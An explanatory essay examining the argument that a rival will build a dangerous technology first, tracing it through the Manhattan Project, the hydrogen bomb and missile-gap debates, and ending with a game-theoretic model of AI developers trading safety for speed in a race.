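# The argument that an adversary will build it first, in the Manhattan Project, the Cold War arms race and AI

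## The argument and its history in brief

The rival argument is the claim that we must build or release a dangerous technology because an adversary will otherwise have it first. Its best-known use began in 1939, when scientists in the United States and Britain urged their governments to look into an atomic bomb because Nazi Germany might be making one. That fear led to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. After the war, American officials and scientists made the same argument about the Soviet Union, first for the hydrogen bomb and then for fleets of bombers and missiles.

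Germany's wartime uranium research never became an industrial effort to make a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) traces how the Allies gradually learned this in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, spoke to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. That November the scientific head of Alsos, the Allied mission that followed the armies into Europe to find out how far German atomic research had got, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Some doubt lingered until the spring of 1945, but by the end of 1944 the reason most often given for building the American bomb had largely disappeared.

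The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany's defeat. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the 1954 security hearing of the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer's lawyer asked whether the tempo of work had changed after the war against Germany ended. "There was, but it was upward," Oppenheimer replied, adding that the laboratory wanted the weapon ready before the rest of the war was over. The factories were speeding up too. According to the National Park Service, the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944 and reached full production in February 1945. These dates are weak evidence of motive, since planners had chosen the site two years before, but Oppenheimer's answer is harder to attribute to construction schedules.

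### Five premises

Whether the work ought to have slowed depends on what the argument requires. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The weapon is feasible.
2. A rival is building it, or will.
3. The rival's having it first would be far worse.
4. Our building it prevents that outcome or offsets it.
5. The cost and added danger of our hurrying are smaller than the harm avoided.

Two refugee physicists in Britain set out most of this argument in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, which urged a start on the bomb. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote least about the fifth premise, offering only a judgement that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

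The conclusion needs all five, and any one of them can be false even if the other four are true. In Germany, the argument failed on feasibility. German researchers had the same published physics and an obvious rival across the Atlantic, but by mid-1941 they had become pessimistic about any sort of nuclear weapon, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Wellerstein adds that a year later they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans, or anyone else, would succeed. A government that believes this has no reason to race, even if it fears its enemy.

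The premise that the rival is building the weapon, or will, is the one most likely to change while a project is under way. It can be a fair guess one year and false two years later, while the factories are still running. The words "or will" also make the premise hard to refute, because evidence that a rival is not building a weapon today does not show that it won't start tomorrow. This matters a great deal in peacetime, when there is no surrender to settle the question.

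The third premise depends on what nuclear weapons a country already has. A state with none has much to fear from an enemy's first atomic bomb, but a state with a large stock of atomic bombs may lose fairly little if its enemy is first to build a bigger one, because it can already do enormous damage in reply. As for the fourth premise, having a bomb helps only if the enemy fears it, because it does not stop the enemy's bomb from going off.

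People who accept the first four premises can still reject the fifth. Hurrying takes money, but it can also lead the rival to notice the effort and copy it, or result in a weapon made for one purpose being used for another because it is available. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years and still opposed a crash programme. Oppenheimer, its chairman, later explained that members thought such a programme "might weaken rather than strengthen" the country's position.

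### The weapons and the strategy

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron, one of the uncharged particles in the nucleus, strikes another nucleus and splits it in two. This releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) defines the critical mass as the amount of material at which each fission causes, on average, one more.

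Two materials could fuel a bomb. One was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons without splitting. The two forms are too alike chemically to separate by ordinary chemical methods, and the Americans investigated four physical methods at once because nobody knew which would work. The other material, plutonium, hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons inside a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the fuel. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. In the Nagasaki bomb, ordinary explosives placed around plutonium squeezed it until it became critical.

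The gap between research and production matters more to this history than the physics does. A few dozen scientists with university budgets can measure neutrons, stack uranium in a trial reactor and work out on paper that a bomb is possible. Producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium for even one weapon took industrial plants on a scale few countries could afford. The Manhattan Project employed over 130,000 people. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, had grown into a town of about 75,000 by 1945, compared with 6,000 at Los Alamos. Even so, there was not enough material for bombs until the middle of that year. The Germans never got past research. When they surrendered, their physicists were still trying to get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December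 1942.

Production is also much harder to hide. Plants for separating uranium had to be enormous, so failing to find any in Germany was real evidence, though never proof, that Germany was not building a bomb. Frisch and Peierls had expected that such a plant could be small enough to escape notice. If they had been right, almost no amount of spying could have ruled out a German bomb project.

The hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, in which very light nuclei join together and release energy, as they do in the sun. Oppenheimer and a small group studied the idea at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, and scientists called the bomb "the super". Unlike a fission bomb, a fusion bomb does not become unwieldy beyond a certain size. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes the committee, which saw "no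 limit to the explosive power" except the problem of delivering it. The weapon under debate in 1949 was expected to have about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, a Soviet one, had the force of fifty million tons of TNT.

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, could carry a nuclear warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union in about half an hour. A bomber took hours, and fighters could shoot it down on the way. In principle, a country well ahead in ICBMs could destroy the other side's bombers on their airfields, so American politicians in the late 1950s argued fiercely over how many launchers the Soviet Union had. The supposed Soviet lead was called the "missile gap".

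Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it in kind. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the bomb in Liverpool and then at Los Alamos, gave the wartime version of this argument in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. He said that if Hitler could have the bomb, the only way to keep him from using it was to have one too and threaten retaliation. Frisch and Peierls likewise argued that because no shelter would be effective on a large scale, the best reply to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They concluded that production should begin even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

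Strictly, this is an argument for matching an enemy's bomb, not for building one first. But Frisch and Peierls also gave a reason not to wait. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would have no answer to it during those months. The argument also depends on having an enemy with a bomb to deter, and Japan had no bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual change after that, from a deterrent against a German bomb to a first-strike weapon against a country without nuclear arms.

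### Timeline, 1938–1961

The dates up to 1950 come mostly from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, and those for the missile gap from the CIA (1975) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover the fission of uranium in Berlin.
- April 1939: Germany begins a secret uranium research programme.
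- 2 August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter warning Roosevelt of uranium bombs; it arrives in October.
- 1 September 1939: Germany invades Poland.
- March 1940: Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum in Britain.
- 7 December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war.
- 19 January 1942: Roosevelt approves production of an atomic bomb.
- June 1942: Germany cuts its uranium work back to a modest scale; Roosevelt gives the American project to the Army.
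- 2 December 1942: Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- November 1944: Alsos finds strong evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans never got beyond research.
- 7 May 1945: Germany surrenders.
- 16 July 1945: Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control of atomic research, which the Soviet Union opposes.
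- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 30 October 1949: The General Advisory Committee advises against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.
- 31 January 1950: President Truman orders faster work on the hydrogen bomb.
- 25 June 1950: North Korea invades South Korea.
- 9 October 1950: Truman approves a $1.4 billion expansion of the nuclear weapons plants.
- November 1952: The United States tests its first full-scale hydrogen device.
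- November 1955: The Soviet Union tests a hydrogen bomb of comparable design.
- Mid-1950s: Americans fear a Soviet lead in long-range bombers, the "bomber gap".
- August 1957: The Soviet Union announces a successful ICBM test.
- October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite.
- September 1961: US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength to 10–25 launchers, and the missile gap ends.

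### Three views of the argument

One view is that building was a prudent precaution, because so much was at stake and so little was known that even a modest chance of a rival's success justified it. Another is that fear of a rival caused the race, because each side's precautions alarmed the other and gave it a reason to build. A third is that the rival served as a justification for people who wanted the weapons for other reasons, such as beating Japan quickly, gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union or finding out whether the physics worked.

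Rotblat met all three views at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls joining the work to prevent a Nazi victory and hearing the Danish physicist Niels Bohr predict a nuclear arms race between East and West. He also recalls General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this some forty years later and vouched for the general's meaning but not his exact words. The views can be true of different people, or of the same people at different times. By Wellerstein's account, Rotblat was the only one who left when the need to prevent a Nazi victory lapsed, at the end of 1944.

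The views differ most clearly on what should happen when a rival turns out to be less of a threat than feared. People who want the weapon only as insurance stop building it once the danger has passed, allowing for a period of honest doubt, while people who wanted it anyway continue and find another reason or another rival.

They also disagree about what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had held back. If it would have built atomic and hydrogen bombs anyway, American restraint would have achieved little, and the idea that fear drove the race is much weaker. If Soviet leaders were partly responding to American programmes, then the programmes Americans pursued as insurance also encouraged the Soviet effort, an effect their supporters had not taken into account.

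The last disagreement is over estimates of the rival's strength. An overestimate alone is weak evidence of self-interest, since careful analysts also tend to guess high. Stronger evidence comes from whose estimates were highest, whether those people stood to gain from a larger programme, and how quickly the estimates fell when better information arrived.

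## The case that building first was prudent

The insurance case defends the American bomb as a precaution, which requires only a modest chance that Germany would build one, not evidence that it came close. Physicists at Columbia University in New York were reasoning this way within weeks of hearing about fission. In *Reminiscences*, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard (1968) recalls going with his colleague Isidor Rabi to ask Enrico Fermi why he had dismissed the idea of a uranium chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when Rabi asked what that meant, put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

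The first precautions were attempts to keep research and uranium from Germany, not to build a bomb. Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside Germany to keep their results private, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published in March 1939 and the Columbia physicists followed in April. That July, Szilard and another Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, began to worry that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. They went to Albert Einstein for help warning Belgium because he knew its queen, and this plan led to the letter to Roosevelt.

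In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) thought a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb "much less certain", and possibly too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He asked Roosevelt to appoint a go-between with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help pay for experiments, but he did not ask for a bomb. His evidence about Germany, given in one short paragraph at the end, was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German diplomat worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

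The government's response was as modest as the request. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, puts the first grant at $6,000 for uranium oxide and total spending by November 1941 at about $300,000. This spending is hard to fault as insurance, because it was a tiny amount to spend against an enormous possible loss.

Frisch and Peierls went much further in March 1940, when they urged Britain to start production. They did so because they now believed that about a pound of uranium-235 would explode, an estimate that proved far too low, and not because they had learned anything new about Germany. They had "no information that the same idea has also occurred to other scientists" and considered it quite possible that nobody in Germany had thought of it. But the theoretical data were all in print, so a German physicist could have worked it out. They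 therefore argued on the assumption that Germany had the weapon or would get it.

They also suggested ways to check whether Germany was building a bomb. Britain could watch the uranium mines under German control, look for German purchases abroad and find out what Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method, was doing. They doubted that Britain should ever use such a bomb, since it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. They proposed it as insurance against a German bomb, and it would have had little purpose without that risk.

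### A reason that did not need Germany

The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to test the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief" but reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost around £5 million, and that such a plant could produce enough for one bomb before 1944. According to Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, one member, James Chadwick, had concluded that spring that a bomb was "inevitable". But Sir Henry Tizard, who had appointed the committee, still thought the chance of anything of real military significance was "very low", according to *Britain's Early Input* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014).

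The committee gave Germany one paragraph. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons and so helps a reactor to run. This was its only evidence about the enemy, and the committee had itself decided that heavy water was of little immediate use in war. It added that the Germans might have realised this too, and that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". Given this reasoning, it is hard to think of a finding about heavy water that would have reassured the committee.

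The committee also considered the objection that the war might end before the bombs were ready. It replied that the effort would not be wasted unless complete disarmament followed, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" so decisive. This argument was made without mentioning Germany and does not depend on a German threat. The risk is that some country will at some time have the bomb when Britain does not, and defeating one enemy would not remove it. So in 1941, four years before Germany's defeat, the committee had already given a reason to carry on without a German threat.

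The remark can be read innocently, because if Chadwick was right that the bomb was inevitable, wanting one after the war was as prudent as wanting one during it. It was also a single sentence in a technical report, and the committee was not making policy. But people who did make policy soon expressed the same thought. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, pressed the case in August 1941. Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* quotes his warning that the Germans might use a bomb to win the war or to "reverse the verdict after they had been defeated". Cherwell still had Germany in mind, but he no longer treated its defeat as the end of the danger. Churchill, who said he was quite content with existing explosives, approved the work because "we must not stand in the path of improvement".

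The report had its greatest effect in the United States. Vannevar Bush received a draft in July 1941, and an official American history, OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, credits it with helping to improve the prospects of the American effort. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who had worked with the British committee, flew to the United States in August and found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had locked the British papers in his safe. Oliphant told the American committee's members to drop everything except the bomb, which he said would cost $25 million. In November a review committee under the American physicist Arthur Compton put the cost of separating the uranium alone at $50–100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Better evidence that a bomb would work persuaded the Americans in 1941, while their evidence that Germany was building one had hardly improved.

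### What the fear rested on

Most of what the Americans knew about Germany concerned its ability to build a bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Houghton reports that American scientists put Germany's head start at six months to three years. Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate they expected to lead a German project, had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every offer to stay. Germany held the Czech uranium mines and, the Americans assumed, a great deal of Congolese ore in Belgium. It had also captured the only working heavy-water plant in Europe, in Norway.

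They knew less about German intentions. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist who had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, reached America in January 1940. He said the Germans had forced him out of his institute, and that practically everyone in the country who knew about atomic physics was now going in and out of it. In December 1941 the chemist Harold Urey reported, citing British sources, that Germany was making a paraffin from heavy hydrogen, which Compton thought could only be for a reactor. These reports were good evidence of a uranium programme, which Germany did have, but they did not show how big it was or whether its aim was a bomb.

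Wellerstein considers the fear that Germany would build the bomb first arguably justified until the middle of 1942, because the United States and Germany had been in similar positions. Each had a government committee that assigned research to universities, and neither had started production. The two countries then took opposite courses at almost the same time. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's conclusion that German officials and scientists did not think nuclear weapons could be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly.

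Compton, who by then led the reactor research in Chicago, wrote his best-known memo to Bush on 22 June 1942. "If the Germans know what we know—and we dare not discount their knowledge", he wrote, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein finds no basis for this date except the conservative assumption that the Germans were as clever and as well informed as the Americans. Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work, and in the same memo he asked for a secret service effort to find and disrupt it.

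But he had heard a rumour. Houghton found a letter of 1 June in which Szilard told Compton that the Germans had "got a chain reaction going". The rumour was false. Szilard had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from a traveller from Switzerland, who was himself repeating what he had heard. By 15 July Compton was citing "apparently reliable information", probably the same story, that the Germans had a chain reaction, and he guessed that it had been running for two or three months. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, he had estimated that the United States would need at least a year after its first chain reaction to make radioactive material for use as a weapon. He now warned that the Germans might already have such material and that British factories were in danger.

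The fear was sincere. Houghton quotes the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who recalled that some men on the project expected a radioactive attack on Chicago on Christmas Day 1942 and sent their families to the country. But the fear also grew for reasons unconnected with Germany. During the first half of 1942, American scientists cut their estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and raised the expected force of the explosion from 600 tons of TNT to about 2,000. Houghton argues that this progress explains why the fear peaked that summer, since whatever the Americans could do, the Germans could presumably do too. This reasoning made Germany look more dangerous whenever American work went well. It was fair as an inference about physics, but much weaker as an inference about whether the German government would pay for the factories.

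By the end of the year the tone was calmer. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) told the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff that a German bomb in 1943 was "highly improbable". He thought Germany might still be six months or a year ahead, but he had so little information that he called such comparisons "nearly pure speculation". An earlier study had found nothing unusual at the main uranium mines in German-held south-eastern Europe. Activity at these mines was one of the signs that Frisch and Peierls had proposed watching.

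Bush nevertheless recommended the whole programme, which would cost about $400 million. He had $85 million. He was prepared to recommend it because nobody knew how far the Germans had got, so the decision to go into full production did not depend on Compton's date. Like the MAUD Committee, he also considered what would happen after the war. Even if the war ended first, he wrote, the United States must be among the nations with atomic power plants, especially if these also produced an explosive.

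### The insurance calculation

The reasoning fits into one inequality. Build if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival gets there first, L is the harm that would follow if it did and we had nothing, and r is the share of that harm we would avert by building. C is the remaining cost of building plus any danger that building adds. The numbers below are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary because only the comparison between the two sides matters.

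L should be large, because a Germany with the only bombs "would have forced us to surrender", as Szilard said in a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics. Let L be 1,000. Suppose that in 1942 a careful official gave Germany a one in five chance of being first and thought that an American bomb would avert half the harm. Let C be 20, with 16 for money, materials and skilled labour and 4 for added danger. The left side is then 100, five times C. The official could be badly wrong about Germany and still be right to build, because the two sides balance only when p falls to 4 per cent. This is the main strength of the insurance case, and Rabi's reply to Fermi made the same point in another form.

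By late 1944, after the Alsos findings, p was close to zero. But C had fallen too, because most of the factories had been built and money already spent does not count. The table assumes that the remaining cost had dropped from 16 to 1, while the danger stayed at 4.

| | p | r | L | p × r × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | Build |
| Late 1944, accepting the Alsos evidence | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | Stop |
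| Late 1944, with some doubt remaining | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Continue |

The fall in C is an argument for finishing. It lowers the break-even chance from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, so someone could sensibly complete the project on odds that would not have justified starting it. General Groves, who refused to treat British intelligence about Germany as final, could have justified several more months of work with a p of only 2 per cent. The insurance case therefore justifies some delay between the first good news and a decision to stop, but not indefinite work, because the danger in C does not shrink as money is spent. Bush mentioned one such danger in 1942, a very slight chance that a reactor would destroy all life over a large area. Other dangers, such as the chance that someone would use the bomb merely because it existed, grew as the bomb neared completion.

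The value of r is also doubtful, because it depends on the enemy fearing a counter-threat. Houghton quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who was sure that Hitler "would not have hesitated for a moment" to use atomic bombs against England. That makes a German bomb look more frightening, which raises L, but it also suggests that threats might not have restrained Hitler, which lowers r. By late 1944 Hitler was losing the war and had even less reason to hold back.

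With p near zero, anyone who wanted to continue needed something else on the left side. It could be a benefit unrelated to Germany, such as ending the war with Japan sooner, though that is no longer insurance against a rival's bomb. It could also be a different rival, as the Soviet Union later was in the case for the hydrogen bomb. The MAUD Committee's sentence about "no nation" in effect replaces Germany's p with the chance that some country will someday build the bomb, which never falls to zero.

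### What the calculation leaves out

If L is large enough, the inequality favors building at almost any p. With L at 100,000, the late-1944 case for stopping becomes a case for continuing, on the same evidence about Germany. Wellerstein makes this point about Groves, who found a German bomb so unacceptable that the possibility of one "could be used to justify nearly anything". A government that reasons like this needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop, and none of the documents of 1939 to 1942 contains such a test. Frisch and Peierls came closest with their list of things to watch to detect a German project, but they did not say what Britain should do if nothing turned up.

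There were also options besides building and doing nothing. Szilard's first ideas were secrecy and keeping Congolese uranium out of German hands, and Compton wanted agents to disrupt the German work. Each could lower p for much less than the price of a factory, though none could guarantee that Germany would fail. Gathering intelligence would have cost even less. The calculation in 1942 depended on p, which nobody had tried very hard to measure. Houghton dates serious American intelligence efforts to the summer of 1943, when the government put Groves in charge of them. The estimates of p did not come from neutral parties, either. Wellerstein accepts that Compton's fears were genuine, but points out that they were also self-serving, since they encouraged more effort on the project he wanted to speed up.

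The most important omission is the effect of our building on other countries. A large project shows outsiders that the weapon is feasible and gives spies something to steal, and a finished weapon gives other governments a reason to want their own. So building protects against one rival but may raise a third party's p. Strictly, this effect belongs in C, as part of the added danger, but the 4 units above include almost nothing for it. Suppose that a third country's bomb would do half as much harm as a German one, or 500 units. If American building made that bomb 16 percentage points more likely, it would add 80 to C and cancel the whole advantage of building in 1942.

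Nobody could have known the true figure, and in 1942, with Germany undefeated, it was natural to put the nearer danger first. But people could already imagine the later one. That December, Bush told his superiors that atomic energy raised questions of post-war international relations "of the greatest gravity", and that the government had so far left them entirely unresolved. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), many of the project's scientists began to fear a post-war nuclear arms race from 1943, as the fear of a German bomb faded.

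Frisch and Peierls wanted their memorandum kept secret because even a rumour about uranium separation might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. Word did get out, but to the Soviet Union, which was by then fighting on Britain's side. According to OSTI, the British government's internal discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb project.

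## The case that fear of a rival creates the race

The insurance calculation gives little weight to the danger that building a weapon will turn a possible rival into a real one. Several Manhattan Project scientists warned before the first bomb existed that this could happen with the Soviet Union.

### Warnings from inside the project

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He worried that Britain and the United States were hiding it from their Soviet ally. He spent much of 1944 trying to persuade both governments to raise the subject with Moscow before the bomb was ready, though he did not ask anyone to stop the project. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes much of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. In it, he warned that without an agreement on control, the lasting danger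 to everyone could outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great".

Bohr expected the advantage to be temporary because the bomb was proving easier to make than anyone had thought. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) pointed out that physicists all over the world already knew the principles, that the project had needed much less effort than expected, and that the scientists kept finding simpler ways to produce the materials. Other countries could hope to find these methods too.

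Bohr's remedy was openness between countries about their scientific work, industry and military preparations, so that nobody could make a bomb in secret. This would have removed much of the uncertainty that the argument about a rival depends on, since a government that can inspect its rival's factories has less reason to assume the worst. Bohr also thought the offer had to come early, and warned in March 1945 that if it came when preparations for a competition were well advanced, it might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

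Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took Bohr's advice. Oppenheimer told the story in a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) edited for publication in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Churchill gave Bohr an unhappy interview in which Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt saw him in late August 1944 and left him enormously encouraged. But on 19 September, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, not a public announcement.

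Stalin might not have listened. Oppenheimer admired Bohr but knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope on that score". Bohr's appeals are therefore better evidence that people foresaw the race than that they could have prevented it.

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were worried about what would follow. Seven of them, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) examined the ways the United States might hope to stay safe on its own and rejected each one.

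Secrecy would fail because the basic science was common knowledge. Russian physicists had understood it in 1940 and could repeat the American work "within a few years", however hard the United States tried to hide it. Buying up the raw materials would fail too. Western countries controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and assuming that it had no large reserves would be rash.

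The remaining option was to outproduce everyone else. Franck and colleagues accepted that American industry could make more and better bombs but denied that this would bring safety. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities in advance and explode them all at once. A country afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be tempted to do so, particularly if it suspected the United States of aggressive intentions. So a large American stockpile, built for protection, could make an attack more likely.

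The Franck Report identified only two real protections: an international agreement with inspections, or the dispersal of American cities and industry across the countryside. It argued that every great power had reason to want an agreement and that only a lack of trust stood in the way. It therefore opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would find it hard to believe in the peaceful intentions of a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island instead.

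The Franck Report also considered what to do if no agreement was possible. If a race was inevitable, it argued, the United States should delay the start, so even a demonstration of the bomb might be a mistake. Without one, other countries would have to enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", not knowing that a bomb would work. Meanwhile the Americans could use the five or six years they needed to build a substantial stockpile. This is an argument for restraint even if the rival will compete. The report admitted, however, that Congress might not pay for a weapon nobody had seen.

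The committee also estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and a hydrogen bomb comparable to the American design six years after that. The forecast looks very good, but it came true partly because espionage had helped the Soviet scientists, which the committee had not counted on. The committee also expected the race to start in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration. By then Soviet intelligence had probably known about the project for nearly four years.

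The report changed nothing. Arthur Compton forwarded it with a covering memo that, in Byers's reading, was meant to weaken its effect. Four days later, an official scientific panel made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Ernest Lawrence saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and his 69 co-signers explained that they had worked on the bomb because they feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which a counterattack in kind might be the only defence. With Germany beaten, they wrote, "this danger is averted". They now feared that rival powers would hold such weapons without control, leaving every nation's cities in constant danger of destruction. They thought that America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint",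 and that a country which used the bomb first would find it harder to bring the weapon under control afterwards.

The petition was milder than its reputation. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them, and they accepted that he might then have to consider using it. They did not say that building the bomb had been wrong.

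### How precautions become threats

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" for the pattern that Franck's committee had described, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

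Atomic bombs met both conditions. Franck and colleagues thought that no other kind of warfare favoured the aggressor so heavily. A bomb kept only for retaliation also looks exactly like one kept for a first strike. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a British bomb as a counter-threat, but no foreign government could have verified that purpose by looking at the bomb.

Two cautious governments can fall into this trap even if neither misjudges anything. But both have to want safety more than conquest, and Hitler did not, so American restraint would not have persuaded him to keep the peace. Each side also has to notice what the other is doing. German scientists thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed, so only the American side was racing. The theory therefore explains little about the race with Germany. It fits the later contest with the Soviet Union much better, because Soviet leaders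 knew about the American bomb and had to decide how to respond.

The political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" suits the German case better. A state arms suboptimally when its build-up is, in a phrase quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, "poorly matched to its security environment". Not every arms race is suboptimal, because a state with a dangerous and well-armed enemy may be right to build. A state can also arm suboptimally without provoking anyone, by spending heavily against a threat that doesn't exist.

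### A model of a dangerous race

A race can also make the technology itself more dangerous, because people in a hurry take fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model also applies to any other technology that is risky to build quickly.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that the technology works without a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

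Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each knows both figures, and enmity is 1. If the leader, wanting to be careful, chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.1. The other team can then choose 0.25, score 0.15 and win. It would have only a one in four chance of avoiding disaster, but it prefers that to losing. The rival could score as much as 0.4 by dropping every precaution, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, or slightly below, to be sure of winning. The better team then wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of a disaster that neither team wants.

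With less enmity, the leader can afford more care. Call the lead in capability d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the trailing team has to accept a safety level just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking therefore pays only when

s − d > (1 − e) × s, which means s > d / e

The leader can safely choose a safety level of up to d / e, capped at 1. In the example, halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster to 60 per cent.

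The most surprising result is that more information can make the race less safe. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that neither team knows even its own. At full enmity, both settle on a safety level of 0.5. Giving up 0.01 of safety then lowers a team's expected payoff by 0.005, because it wins only half the time. It also raises the team's chance of winning by about 0.01, and a win is worth 0.5, so the gain is also 0.005 and neither team benefits from changing its level. If both teams instead know both capabilities, the leader keeps a safety level equal to its lead, which averages only a third.

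| Chance of disaster with two teams | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both know that the lead is 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
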